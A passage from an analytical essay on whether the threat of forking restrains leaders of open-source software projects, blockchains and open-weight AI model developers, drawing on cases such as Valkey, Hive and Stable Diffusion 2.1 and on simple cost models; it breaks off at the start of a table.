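It is less clear how many users moved, because Foster counted only contributors. In a survey by Percona, a company that sells database support, 70% of Redis users said the new licence had made them look for an alternative, and 75% were testing, considering or already using Valkey. The second figure includes people who were only considering Valkey, and Percona had a commercial interest in the result. Still, Foster wrote in an article for OpenUK, a British industry body, that the forks were taking at least some use away from the originals.

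### Why the vendors went ahead

The threat of a fork did not deter any of the three vendors from imposing the new licences. The threat to HashiCorp was public. Over 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported a manifesto asking the company to change its mind. Robertson quotes the organisers' later statement that they had received no response by August 25, 2023, fifteen days after the licence change, and had created the fork.

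HashiCorp may have doubted that the manifesto's signatories would follow through. Signing takes little effort, and in the end only 11 organisations did a noticeable amount of work on the fork. Fogel advises against threatening to fork in order to win an argument, because everyone knows that a fork probably won't last if it fails to attract developers. He suggests lining up supporters privately and announcing the fork only when they are ready.

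However, knowing about the threat may not have been enough to restrain the vendors, because they did not need the people who were threatening to leave. Elastic employees wrote nearly all of Elasticsearch, so the company had few outside developers to lose. It regarded AWS, the most important user, mainly as a competitor and wanted it gone, so a threat by AWS to leave had little force. In the 2024 post announcing its return to open source, Elastic said it had changed the licence because of problems with AWS and market confusion over AWS's version. It had expected a fork to follow.

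Fogel's argument works better for a project that depends on people its leader doesn't employ, because the project loses their labour if they leave. Redis should have been such a case, since outsiders made more than half the changes and the company had promised in 2018 that the licence would never change. The company risked changing the licence anyway and lost those outside contributors.

Foster and Germonprez's longer paper, *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), examines how the participants in the same three cases justified themselves. It is a netnography, a study of a community through what its members do and write online. The study found that the vendors accused others of freeriding, or profiting from work without contributing to it, and used this to justify changing the rules unilaterally. Contributors and users then rebelled by moving to a fork. Each side could therefore see itself as defending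 the project from people taking advantage of it.

Three forks cannot show how often threats fail, because Foster chose cases in which the vendor had gone ahead with a restrictive licence and a fork had followed. A company that considered such a licence but dropped the idea for fear of a fork would not appear in the data. This may happen very often, but the evidence is mostly testimony from experienced people like Fogel. Their testimony deserves some weight, but we can't use it to estimate the frequency.

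Vendors can also restrict a project in ways that are less likely to provoke a fork. In February 2024, Buoyant, the company behind the networking tool Linkerd, began reserving the ready-to-run stable versions for its customers but kept the source code open. Eight months later it announced that its recurring revenue had doubled and it was profitable, and it hired more people to work on Linkerd. Foster and Germonprez report no fork. They contrast Linkerd with Puppet, a tool for managing computers, whose owner Perforce slowed the release of its source code. Users and consultants forked Puppet as OpenVox in January 2025.

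Foster cites an analysis by Rachel Stephens of the research firm RedMonk, who found no evidence that relicensing had improved the financial results of several vendors that tried it. If companies come to believe this, they will expect to gain less from restricting a licence, and even a modest threat of a fork might deter them.

### Did the forks bring the licences back?

Elastic returned to open source in August 2024 by adding the AGPL as an option alongside its two restrictive licences. The AGPL is an approved open-source licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share their changes. Redis also added the AGPL with Redis 8 in May 2025. At first sight, these changes look like a late success for the forks.

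The companies gave a different account. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, denied that the 2021 change had been a mistake. According to a Chinese translation of the announcement on CSDN, a site for programmers, Banon argued that Elastic could change the licence again only because it had acted three years earlier. He said AWS was by then committed to its own fork, the confusion over names had mostly gone, and relations between the companies had improved. Redis's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, similarly wrote that the new licence had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt relations with the Redis community.

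Companies dislike admitting that they backed down, so these explanations need some scepticism, but they fit the order of events. In both cases the fork probably contributed to the return, partly by giving the cloud providers an alternative. Once they had switched, the vendor had less reason to keep them out. Trollope's remark about the community suggests that lost goodwill mattered too, which is closer to what Fogel would predict. Both forks continued after the returns, and OpenSearch moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, less than three weeks after Elastic's announcement.

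The concession also came three years late, so it was worth less than one made in advance. By then, users had already spent time and money deciding whether to switch.

### io.js and LibreOffice

Two older forks show how much the outcome depends on the leader's response. In 2014, developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, were unhappy with how the company Joyent managed it. They created a fork called io.js and promised faster, more predictable releases under open governance. Robertson found no statement from Joyent about the fork that year. By 2015, its chief executive, Scott Hammond, was arguing that a neutral, community-led forum should govern the project. Joyent gave up control to a new foundation, and the two projects merged under it later that year.

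Joyent met both conditions in the model Schoppa describes. It needed the developers who had left, and it could concede without losing much, since it could still sell services built on Node.js. The developers got the governance they wanted, so they had no reason to maintain a separate project.

The office suite OpenOffice.org did fork, after Oracle acquired it in 2010 by buying Sun Microsystems. That September, a group of volunteers from the project set up the Document Foundation, started LibreOffice, and invited Oracle to join them and donate the old name. Oracle refused. In 2011 it gave the code and the name to a different non-profit, the Apache Software Foundation, but by then many developers and the main Linux distributions had switched to LibreOffice. Both programs still exist. Rickard's *Threat of the Hard Fork* lists LibreOffice, the database MariaDB and the automation tool Jenkins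 as three forks that followed takeovers by Oracle.

Oracle also conceded, in a sense, when it eventually gave up the project. But by then the developers had built their own organisation and moved their users, and Oracle gave the name to someone else, so the developers had little reason to return. A leader who wants to reunite a project probably has to concede while the people who left still see the fork as a way of bargaining.

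### When large companies pay for the fork

A successful relicensing fork may give power to large companies rather than to ordinary users. Amazon is far larger than Redis or Elastic, and Brock remarks that to a small company like Redis, Valkey may look less like the work of rebels than of "The Death Star". Foster's slides for a talk, *Power Dynamics Rug Pulls Other Impact on Sustainability* (2026), describe relicensing as a way for the smaller company to take power back from the cloud providers. On that view, a fork returns the power to the cloud providers, and ordinary users exchange one corporate owner for another.

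OpenSearch supports this objection better than the other two. Amazon owned it for over three years and employed most of its regular contributors. Even in the year before it moved to the Linux Foundation, 40 Amazon employees wrote 63% of the added lines, while six regular outside contributors wrote 11%. A user who wanted something Amazon opposed would have had as much trouble getting it as with Elastic.

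But users don't need to control a fork to benefit from it. Valkey kept Redis's old licence, so a small company can use the software, change it or sell services based on it without asking Amazon. If Amazon later neglected Valkey's users, they could fork it too. Foster thinks these forks are unlikely to change their licences, because no single vendor has the legal rights and control it would need. The rivals Amazon, Google, Huawei and Ericsson all work on Valkey, and each has a reason to object if another tries to take it over.

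This reply is convincing on licences but weaker on everything else, because the people who do the work still choose what to work on, and most of them have employers with their own priorities. Fogel points out that developers are unlikely to join a fork that their employer opposes, even if they privately support it. Belonging to a foundation does not guarantee a project's independence. Linkerd belonged to one when Buoyant restricted its stable versions, but all its maintainers worked for Buoyant.

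Corporate backing therefore makes the threat of a fork much stronger for some complaints than for others. When a restriction hurts Amazon's sales, a fork will have a sponsor within days (Valkey took eight). But when a decision slightly annoys a million people, none of them has enough at stake to pay for years of maintenance. The founder of ClassicPress, a fork of WordPress, complained that feedback on WordPress's new editor had gone unheard. ClassicPress has survived, but WordPress kept the editor.

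## What blockchain splits show about divided communities

In the best-known blockchain splits, nearly all the value ended up on one side, and the people running that side rarely had to give anything up. If the freedom to leave restrains the people in charge anywhere, it should do so on a blockchain. Users can leave one more easily than Redis's users could leave Redis, because a split copies their coins along with the software, even if they took no part in the dispute.

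### How a ledger splits

Each block in the ledger contains a batch of transactions and a fingerprint of the previous block. On Bitcoin, and on Ethereum until 2022, computers called miners compete to add the next block by guessing the answer to a puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. Other computers, called nodes, check each block and ignore any that break the rules, and nobody can force a node's owner to install new rules.

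Suppose the rules limit blocks to 1 megabyte and some developers want to allow 8. The ledger then splits as follows:

1. The developers publish software with the higher limit. It also requires block 500,000 to be larger than 1 megabyte, so that the two sides cannot agree on that block.
2. Some miners and node owners install the new software and others keep the old.
3. A miner with the new software produces a block of 3 megabytes. The updated nodes accept it, but the old ones reject it and keep waiting.
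4. Another miner produces a small block 500,000. The old nodes accept this one and the updated nodes reject it.
5. Each group adds further blocks to the one it accepted. The two ledgers are identical up to block 499,999 and differ from then on.

Owners control their coins with a private key, a secret number that they use to sign payments. After a split, the same key works on both ledgers.

New rules can also be stricter than the old ones. *The forking effect* (Şoiman, Mourey and colleagues, 2023) explains that old software still accepts blocks made under stricter rules, so a majority of miners can introduce such rules without a split. This is called a soft fork. But if only a minority of miners enforces the stricter rules, the majority will eventually produce a block that the minority's nodes reject, and the ledger may split.

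A blockchain split avoids one of the largest obstacles in the software cases, persuading users to move. The new ledger starts with an account for every existing user, and they can keep both kinds of coin and see which does better. Someone still has to maintain the software, miners have to protect the ledger, and shops and exchanges have to accept the coins.

The shared past can also put users at risk. *A Survey on Ethereum Systems Security* (2019) describes replay attacks, which were possible after Ethereum split because neither side had protected its users against them. If Alice paid Bob ten coins on one ledger, Bob could copy the signed payment to the other ledger and receive ten of Alice's coins there too.

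### Ethereum and the stolen money

In 2016 thousands of people put money into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. A thief exploited a flaw in the program and took ether, Ethereum's currency, worth $50 million according to *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), or over $60 million according to *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022). Although Ethereum itself had worked as intended, its leading developers proposed a change that would take the ether back and let the investors withdraw it.

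Ether owners voted on the proposal, with each vote weighted by the amount of ether the voter held. A clear majority was in favour, but the voters held only a small fraction of all ether. The change took effect on July 20, 2016, and most users and miners accepted it. Some refused because they thought a ledger was worthless if its leaders could reverse a payment they disliked. They kept the unaltered ledger running and called it Ethereum Classic.

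The majority rewrote part of the ledger and kept the name Ethereum, so the people who left and had to find a new name were those who had stuck to the original rules.

Ethereum Classic has survived, but in 2025 its coins were together worth only about 1% as much as Ethereum's. Its small size has also made it less safe. *SoK* (Kiayias and Lazos, 2022) explains that a split divides the computing power that protects a ledger, and anyone who controls more than half of the power left on one ledger can attack it. Such an attacker can replace recent blocks and spend the same coins twice, as attackers have done on Ethereum Classic.

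Ethereum's miners had a much stronger reason to leave in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining in a change known as the Merge. Their machines could no longer earn ether, but they were free to continue under the old rules. Some did so on a copy of the ledger called EthereumPoW, though they couldn't make people want the coins they earned there. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) followed five networks that still relied on mining. Right after the change, their computing power briefly reached 41% of what Ethereum's had been. By the end of the study, only about 14% of Ethereum's former power remained on them.

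### Bitcoin and the size of a block

Bitcoin split over a limit on block size that most of its users had probably never heard of. Blocks could hold only 1 megabyte, which restricted the network to a few transactions a second. One camp wanted larger blocks so that payments would stay cheap. The other feared that larger blocks would make nodes expensive to run and leave a few companies in control of the ledger. It preferred an upgrade called SegWit, which made better use of the space. No vote was held, and on August 1, 2017, a group of developers and miners started Bitcoin Cash with a limit of 8 megabytes.

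*Assessing Holistic Impacts of Major Events on the Bitcoin Blockchain Network* (2020) found that, directly afterwards, the value of transactions on the original ledger fell by 54% and the typical queue of unconfirmed transactions grew by 249%. The paper attributes this to supporters of each side selling the other side's coins. That is plausible, but the figures show only that the network was crowded, not what people intended.

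A Bitcoin Cash coin cost roughly a tenth as much as a bitcoin in its first days, and well under 1% as much by 2025. Its supporters also disagreed among themselves, and in November 2018 some split off again to form Bitcoin SV. People who have left over one disagreement can leave just as easily over the next, which makes a breakaway group hard to hold together.

Bitcoin split again on August 8, 2026, this time over a proposal to tighten its rules. BIP 110 would have temporarily limited the data people could store in Bitcoin's blocks. Its supporters set their nodes to reject blocks from miners who did not signal agreement, but nearly all miners ignored them. The developer Luke Dashjr supported the proposal and later wrote a technical specification for the minority's ledger. He estimates in *Draft BIP* that this ledger kept about 0.15% of the computing power.

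With so little computing power, the ledger nearly stopped. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks. At 0.15% of the usual speed, the next adjustment was about 25 years away. Bitcoin Cash had avoided this problem with a rule that quickly lowered the difficulty if blocks came too slowly. The minority added only eight blocks, which normally takes 80 minutes, before switching to a different puzzle that existing mining machines can't work on and making it about four million times easier. The first block with the new puzzle had to contain a newspaper headline from August 30, so the ledger had only those eight blocks for at least three weeks.

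BIP 110's supporters were free to leave and did, but they took with them almost none of the computing power that protected the majority's ledger, so the majority had no need to offer them anything.

### Steem and its new owner

The revolt on Steem targeted a particular person. Steem is the ledger behind Steemit, a social media site that pays people for writing and recommending posts. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) describes how users elect "witnesses", who produce the blocks in place of miners. Users get votes by locking up coins, and each can support up to 30 witnesses. The 20 most popular produce almost all the blocks, so a group with enough coins can choose all 20.

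In February 2020 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit's parent company, which owned about a fifth of all the coins. The company had said it would not vote with them, but the witnesses did not trust Sun to keep that promise and froze the coins. On March 2, three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, locked up their customers' coins and helped Sun vote in new witnesses. Kiayias and Lazos warn more generally that where votes depend on coins, an exchange can vote with coins it only holds for customers.

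The displaced witnesses and other users started a new ledger, Hive, on March 20. It copied Steem's accounts, posts and balances but left out the company's coins. An exact copy would have given Sun the same share of the votes on Hive as on Steem, and he could have taken over again.

Ethereum's majority had also altered balances when it forked, but it did so to undo a theft, whereas Hive's founders took away coins that Sun had bought legally. Many users no doubt thought Sun deserved it, but anyone who owns coins now knows that a fork may leave theirs out. Leaving was also risky for the rebels. In May, Steem's new witnesses seized millions of dollars' worth of coins on the old ledger from accounts linked to the revolt.

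Many of Steem's developers and popular applications moved to Hive. Sun kept the company, the website and the name. Both blockchains were still running in 2025.

### How many splits have lasted

These cases are famous, and famous forks tend to last longer, as the software figures showed. Several lists cover more obscure ones. The investment firm Farside lists 44 coins that forked from Bitcoin or its offshoots, starting with Bitcoin Cash. Şoiman and colleagues list 93 forks of Bitcoin, but theirs includes coins such as Litecoin that never shared Bitcoin's ledger. They classify only 22 of the 93 as hard forks, all of which took place between August 2017 and September 2018.

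None of these lists gives a survival rate. There seems to be no sound survival study of chain splits, and Şoiman and colleagues leave the long-run performance of the new coins to future research. Cryptocurrencies in general offer a rough comparison. According to *Blockchain Lifecycle Prediction* (2026), 52.7% of the nearly seven million tokens listed on one tracking site were no longer trading by early 2025. The paper also counts about 17,000 established cryptocurrencies, around 40% of which were inactive. Most of these were not forks, so the figure for chain splits could be higher or lower.

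Researchers would also have to decide when to count a ledger as dead. A ledger can continue as long as one person runs a computer, and the minority's ledger in 2026 was still technically running when it was producing a block every few days. Coin Metrics' *Evaluating Bitcoin forks with network data* notes that there is no agreed measure of a fork's success. Researchers can count transactions or add up fees, but a fork's promoters can fake both by sending coins to themselves.

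Many of the forks that disappeared probably did not come from serious disagreements within the community. About a third of the 93 date from December 2017, when bitcoin's price was at a peak and the word "Bitcoin" in a coin's name could attract buyers. Fortune (2018) reported that the makers of Bitcoin Gold had set aside 100,000 coins for an endowment, then worth about $19 million, with some 5,000 going to the core team. Names like Bitcoin Pizza and Bitcoin God also do not suggest a deep disagreement over how to run a ledger. We can therefore learn little from the disappearance of such forks about how a serious group of dissenters would fare.

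### Models of forking as discipline

*Blockchain Economics* (2018), by Joseph Abadi and Markus Brunnermeier, describes how forks might restrain the people who run a ledger. A company that keeps a ledger by itself can overcharge users because it alone controls the records. On a blockchain, anyone can become a record-keeper and users can take their records to a fork, so competition should keep charges low.

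Benito Arruñada and Luis Garicano argue in *Blockchain: The Birth of Decentralized Governance* (2018) that the possibility of a split protects members from anyone who would exploit their dependence on the network. But it also makes it harder for members to agree on changes that would benefit everyone, because each group can split off instead.

Alastair Berg and Chris Berg apply the idea to whole societies in *Exit, Voice, and Forking*. In their account, a society forks when it splits into two that share a history but follow incompatible rules. As with software, the people who leave take a copy with them and change the part they disliked.

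Whether people leave a blockchain for a new one depends on whether they expect others to come with them. *An Overview of Forks and Coordination in Blockchain Development* (Yiu, 2021) reports the finding that it is always an equilibrium for everyone to stay on the same ledger, meaning that no one gains by leaving if all the others stay. This is because of the network effect, which makes a currency more useful when more people accept it.

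A small made-up model shows how much portable records help. A user moves to the new ledger if

a × x + b − s > a × (1 − x)

Here a is what it is worth to the user to have everyone else on the same ledger, and x is the share of people the user expects to move. The new rules are worth b more to the user than the old ones, and s is the value of whatever the user would have to leave behind. Rearranged, the user moves if

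x > ½ − (b − s) / 2a

Say a is $100 and b is $20. If leaving means abandoning $50 worth of coins, a user will move only if they expect at least 65% of the others to move too. A chain split reduces s to zero because the user keeps the coins, and the threshold falls to 40%. But even then, a user who expects nobody else to move will stay unless b is more than $100. So a leader could impose a rule that everybody dislikes, costing each user up to $100, as long as users all expect one another to accept it.

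The cases fit this fairly well. Before Ethereum's split, the leading developers and the vote both indicated which way most people would go, and most people went that way. Bitcoin Cash had no such signal, so it attracted mainly those who cared a lot about block size. On Steem, the witnesses users had elected left together over a grievance many users shared. The 2026 minority followed its own rule with almost no miners supporting it, so its members must have valued that rule very highly or badly misjudged what the others would do.

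The model is least accurate for people who only hold coins, because they can keep their coins on both ledgers and wait. It is more accurate for developers, miners and shops, because they have to decide where to spend their time and money.

Abadi and Brunnermeier's prediction fits these cases less well. Records were portable in every case, yet Bitcoin's developers did not accept larger blocks and Sun did not give up control of Steem when threatened with a fork. Sun then lost many of the people who had made the site worth buying. As with Redis, the fork penalized a decision that the threat of it had not prevented. However, Abadi and Brunnermeier's model concerns what record-keepers can charge, and these disputes were mostly about who makes the rules and what they should be. Forks might still keep fees down without settling such disputes.

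If forks hurt the original ledger, bitcoin's price should fall when one takes place. Şoiman and colleagues compared bitcoin's daily returns on days with and without forks, using 85 forks and a statistical model that allows for calm and turbulent periods. They found no significant effect on returns. On the days of the 22 hard forks, returns were an estimated 0.33 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The variance of returns was about 50% higher on those days, so bitcoin's price did become more volatile.

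This is weak evidence that forks don't matter. Their makers usually announce them well in advance, so investors who expected a fork to do damage would have sold before it happened. Most of the 85 forks were also too small to worry anyone. Still, the result suggests that a typical Bitcoin fork puts no visible pressure on the people who stay behind.

According to Yiu, neither ordinary majority voting nor quadratic voting, a proposed alternative, can rule out forks that leave the community worse off. In quadratic voting, n votes cost n² tokens, so ten votes cost 100. This lets a minority with strong feelings outvote a majority that hardly cares. But under either method, people who lose a vote can still leave, and each of them ignores the harm that a smaller network does to everyone else.

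### The old name and the exchanges

Critics can fairly object that the right to copy a ledger is of little use when others decide what the copy's coins are worth. Exchanges have much of this power because they choose which new coins customers can trade and which ledger's coins to sell under the old name. Ethereum Classic seemed likely to fade away until the exchange Poloniex began trading its coins within days of the split. A newcomer who wants bitcoin will buy whatever the exchange calls bitcoin, without reading about the dispute over block sizes.

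Nobody owns the name Bitcoin the way a company owns a trademark, so the two sides have to fight over it. Each wants to win over the people who will never look at the rules in dispute. Dashjr insists that the ledger with 0.15% of the computing power is the real Bitcoin, calls the other "Spamcoin", and accuses its supporters of running a propaganda campaign to convince people otherwise.

| Split | Side that kept the old rules | Side that kept the old name | Side with most of the value or computing power |
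|---|---|---|---|
| **Ethereum, 2016** | Ethereum Classic | Ethereum | Ethereum |
| **Bitcoin, 2017** | Bitcoin | Bitcoin | Bitcoin |
| **Steem, 2020** | Steem | Steem | No clear winner |
| **Bitcoin, 2026** | The majority | The majority, though Dashjr disputes it | The majority |

In both Bitcoin splits, the chain that kept the old rules also kept the old name, so it's hard to tell which mattered more. Ethereum is the only case here that separates the two, and the chain that kept the name ended up more valuable. The name may not have caused this, however. Ethereum's leading developers and most of its users backed that chain, and the name might have gone to the group that was already winning.

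The Steem split is the best evidence that dissenters can manage without the original name. Hive's founders also lost the website, and three large exchanges had voted against them weeks earlier. But Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after users protested, and Binance later listed Hive's coins. Unlike most Bitcoin forks, Hive also began with writers, application developers and ledger operators who already knew one another and had the same reason to leave.

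## Whether forking open-weight models restrains their developers

Forking by itself puts little pressure on a company that trains open-weight models. Users have more leverage when they can switch to a rival's model, and an old copy mainly gives them time to do so. When Hive's founders forked the Steem blockchain, their copy of the ledger worked as well as the original, and developers who could maintain it came with them. Someone who copies a model's weights also gets a working product, but it won't improve unless someone pays for more training, and competing models improve every few months.

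### How the argument changes for models

The threat of a fork can restrain the leader of a software project if users can copy the project, enough of them would switch to the copy, and someone can maintain it. The leader must also know this and prefer making a concession to losing those users. Some of these conditions are easier to meet with AI models, and others are much harder.

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, and users can switch to the copy more easily than they could switch to a copy of a blockchain. A coin is worth little if nobody else accepts it, but a model summarises a contract just as well when only one company uses it. Users can therefore switch without guessing what everyone else will do.

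Maintaining a fork is harder than creating one. Many companies can manage the hardware and ordinary engineering needed to keep a model running, but few can afford the large-scale training needed to keep it competitive.

It is also unclear how much a developer would mind losing these users. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, Alibaba might lose some prestige but no fees. Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would lose revenue if their customers moved to Qwen, so the freedom to copy Alibaba's models may restrain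 them more than it restrains Alibaba.

### Forking, staying and switching

Suppose a company runs an open-weight model and dislikes the terms of the next version. It could fork the model by training its copy further and developing it separately. It could keep using the old version without developing it further. Or it could switch to another developer's open-weight model, which doesn't require a copy of the old one. People often call all three forking, but their costs are very different.

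Under the earlier condition for a software fork, N × g > S + U + L, the yearly burden g that each of N firms escapes must add up to more than the start-up cost S, the upkeep U and the lost upstream improvements L. For a firm that stays on an old model, S and U are close to zero, because the model is already running. L starts small and grows as the developer releases better models. If each year of progress is worth v dollars a year to a firm, then after t years the N firms together lose N × v × t, and the condition becomes

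N × g > N × v × t, or simply g > v × t

N cancels out, so each firm can decide alone. This is an advantage over forking a program or a blockchain, where people have to leave together. The disadvantage is that t only increases.

Switching to a rival's model pays when

g > v × m + c

Here m is how many years the rival's model is behind, and c is the cost of switching, spread over the years. Unlike t, m can stay roughly constant, as long as the rival keeps releasing new weights.

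To illustrate with invented numbers, a developer might attach terms to its new model that cost a firm $60,000 a year. The firm values each year of progress at $40,000 a year, so using a rival's open-weight model that is three months behind would cost it $10,000 a year, plus $15,000 a year for switching. Alternatively, 1,000 firms could together spend $100 million a year on training to keep their fork level with the new model.

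| What the firm does | Yearly cost at the start | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the new terms** | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| **Stays on the old version** | $0 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| **Switches to the rival's model** | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| **Shares the cost of a fork** | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

At first the firm does best by staying where it is, but after seven and a half months, switching to the rival becomes cheaper. Without a rival, the firm would hold out for 18 months and then accept the new terms, so the developer could get them accepted by waiting. With the rival, the developer can't charge much more than $25,000 for long. Forking never saves the firm money here, and would be cheaper than the new terms only if at least 1,667 firms shared the cost.

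The example slightly overstates the appeal of the old version, because a new model is usually better on the day it comes out. It also assumes that v is the same for everyone. A company that uses a model to sort support tickets may gain almost nothing from a better one and can keep its old copy for years, but a company that sells a coding tool can't, because its competitors will offer the newer model. An old copy therefore protects users best in routine work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter forecast, predicts that people will increasingly adopt open models for repetitive automation.

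Forking is worth the expense for a company with an unusually large stake in the resulting model. Cursor was willing to spend heavily on further training of Kimi K2.5 because the result, Composer 2, was its main product. That fork probably matters less to Moonshot, which lost no business with Cursor's customers, than to the closed developers whose coding models compete with Composer. Tunguz reports in *The great segmentation*, a post on an investor's blog, that OpenAI cut off Cursor's access to its models on November 12, 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, and that OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract. Cursor could still offer Composer because nobody could cut off its access to weights it already held.

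### How quickly a copy ages

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high on an index that rates old and new models on a common scale.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the company released its weights on November 4, 2026. On December 3 it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. By the definition of this measure, a copy that nobody improves falls one more day behind every day. The measure doesn't show how much the added delay matters, which depends on the task.

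Further training can slow the decline, but most people who fine-tune models don't seem to be adding the kind of ability that a new generation brings. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, checked this for one large improvement, the ability to work with images as well as text. Among 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text models, only 50 (0.218%) were labelled as models for images and text. Of the 1,063 fine-tunes with that label, 1,005 came from a parent model that already had it.

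So users got this ability mainly through new models, about 60% of which had no recorded parent. Some of the models without a recorded parent probably reused an existing text model, and the labels come from uploaders, so the true share of conversions may be higher. Even if it were ten times higher, someone who kept an old text model and waited for the community to add vision to it would usually not have got it. The developers of several major families also took a long time to release their own versions. The first image model in the Chinese GLM family came about 26 months after the first text model.

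### Derivatives on Hugging Face

If forks restrained developers, there should be long-lived derivatives that develop in their own direction and take users from the original models. Two large studies of Hugging Face give some idea of how common such derivatives are, though neither was designed to test whether forks restrain developers.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the study of 1.86 million models, builds family trees from Hugging Face's records, in which uploaders can name the model theirs is based on. The data also include each model's licence, language, task and description. Cebrian, who used the same data, counts 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models. There must be fewer derivatives than links, because a merged model has several parents.

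Most lines of descent seem to end quickly, at least in the one family the researchers describe in detail. IBM's granite-3.1 had 146 derivatives in five generations, but only two of its eighteen direct descendants had descendants of their own. Both were fine-tunes, and one had far more descendants than the other. The ten largest families on the site grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all, as we would expect if people adapt a model while it is new and then move on to the next one.

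The researchers also compared models by their listed traits and found that, on average, two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Their makers were apparently changing the model in similar ways, for instance by limiting it to English. This looks more like many people making the same minor changes than separate groups taking a model in rival directions.

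Derivatives surprisingly tended to carry more permissive licences than their parents, and models under Meta's Llama 3 licence were typically upstream of models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Meta's terms bind people who build on its model, so some uploaders were granting rights they didn't have. They escaped a restriction by ignoring it, without creating a fork that could compete with Meta. A hobbyist whom Meta will never sue can do this, but a large company can't rely on it. A developer that wants fees from large companies therefore has little reason to care about hobbyists who ignore its licence.

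The second study, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examines which models people download. Hugging Face, which employs several of the researchers, supplied its complete weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads. The more than one million excluded models accounted for 2.4% of the total.

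Downloads were also concentrated in a small share of the remaining models. The 200 most popular models of each week came to 2,875 different models over the five years. These were about a third of 1% of the 851,000, but they accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

The companies at the top have changed, however. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Since then, the share held by developers outside the top 20 has grown from about 20% to more than half, even when the researchers credited each derivative's downloads to the maker of its base model. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, DeepSeek accounted for 9.6% of downloads and Alibaba's Qwen team for 4.6%. The largest share, 16.4%, belonged to lmstudio-community, a group that mostly repackages other developers' models to run on personal computers.

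Google and Meta thus lost most of their lead within a few years because people downloaded other developers' models. Forks of their own models can't explain the loss, since the researchers credited downloads of a fork to the original developer. This is the best evidence in either study that switching matters more than forking, but it is indirect. A download doesn't show what the user was running before, or whether they left because of something the old developer had done.

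Neither study follows derivatives until work on them stops, so there are no survival figures like those for software forks. But the download records include one old model that stayed popular after its developer lost interest in it. In August 2024, the company Runway took down the original Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Others put the weights back up, and two of these new pages together had 3.5% of downloads in the following year, more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most popular single entry.

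These downloads may exaggerate how many people still use the model. The researchers warn that automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses. For example, one popular program for running models downloads a small Meta model whenever the program's developers test a change. To avoid counting such downloads, the researchers excluded models more than a year old, but an old model with a new page would be treated as recent.

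### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Llama's licences

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still popular partly because many users had refused to switch to version 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022. The company had trained 2.0 on images strictly filtered to remove nudity and had replaced the component that interprets the user's text. Users complained that the new model drew people badly and no longer recognised many artists' names. Hobbyists had also already made many adaptations for 1.5.

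Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter. The company said it had listened to its users and that the strict filter had removed too many pictures of people. This is about as close as any model developer has come to Fogel's leader who concedes, and it happened without a fork. Users only had to keep using their copies of the old version.

It doesn't prove that their refusal caused the change. The strict filter had mistakenly removed many harmless pictures, so Stability AI had a good reason to fix it anyway, and complaints alone might have been enough. The company also conceded only in part, since 2.1 still filtered out adult images. To the extent that the refusal did restrain the company, it did so by weakening a safeguard.

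Meta's licences became less restrictive too, and the cause is even harder to establish. The first Llama, released in February 2023, was for research only. Llama 2, released in July 2023, allowed commercial use, except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which needed Meta's permission. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 also forbade people to use the model's output to improve other language models. Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but required anyone who trained a model on Llama's output to begin its name with "Llama".

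By then several rivals, among them the French company Mistral, were offering good models under Apache 2.0, so Meta had reason to worry that developers would go elsewhere. But Meta also said it wanted its models to become an industry standard, and looser terms would serve that aim even without the threat of losing developers. Forks of Llama are unlikely to have caused the looser terms, because they spread Meta's model further and left Meta in charge of the next one.

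Other developers have tightened their terms even though users can leave. Tunguz reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released a small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. Two days later, it required companies with revenue above $10 billion to undergo a review before hosting its flagship model. This restriction mainly affects a few very large companies. They could most easily afford to train their own models, so Z.ai must have judged that they would rather negotiate.

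### How close the nearest rival is

The threat of switching is weak when the alternative model isn't very good, as was often the case in 2023. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* combined four tests into one score, on which Meta's Llama 2 reached 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 75.7. On a similar scale for the next generation, DeepSeek V3 reached 94.1 in December 2024, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

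On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index that Raschka used. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, and Amazon's Ergo led the American ones with 323. This put Kimi 93 days behind the closed models and Ergo 177 days. The lag at release has varied a lot without a clear trend:

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
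|---|---|
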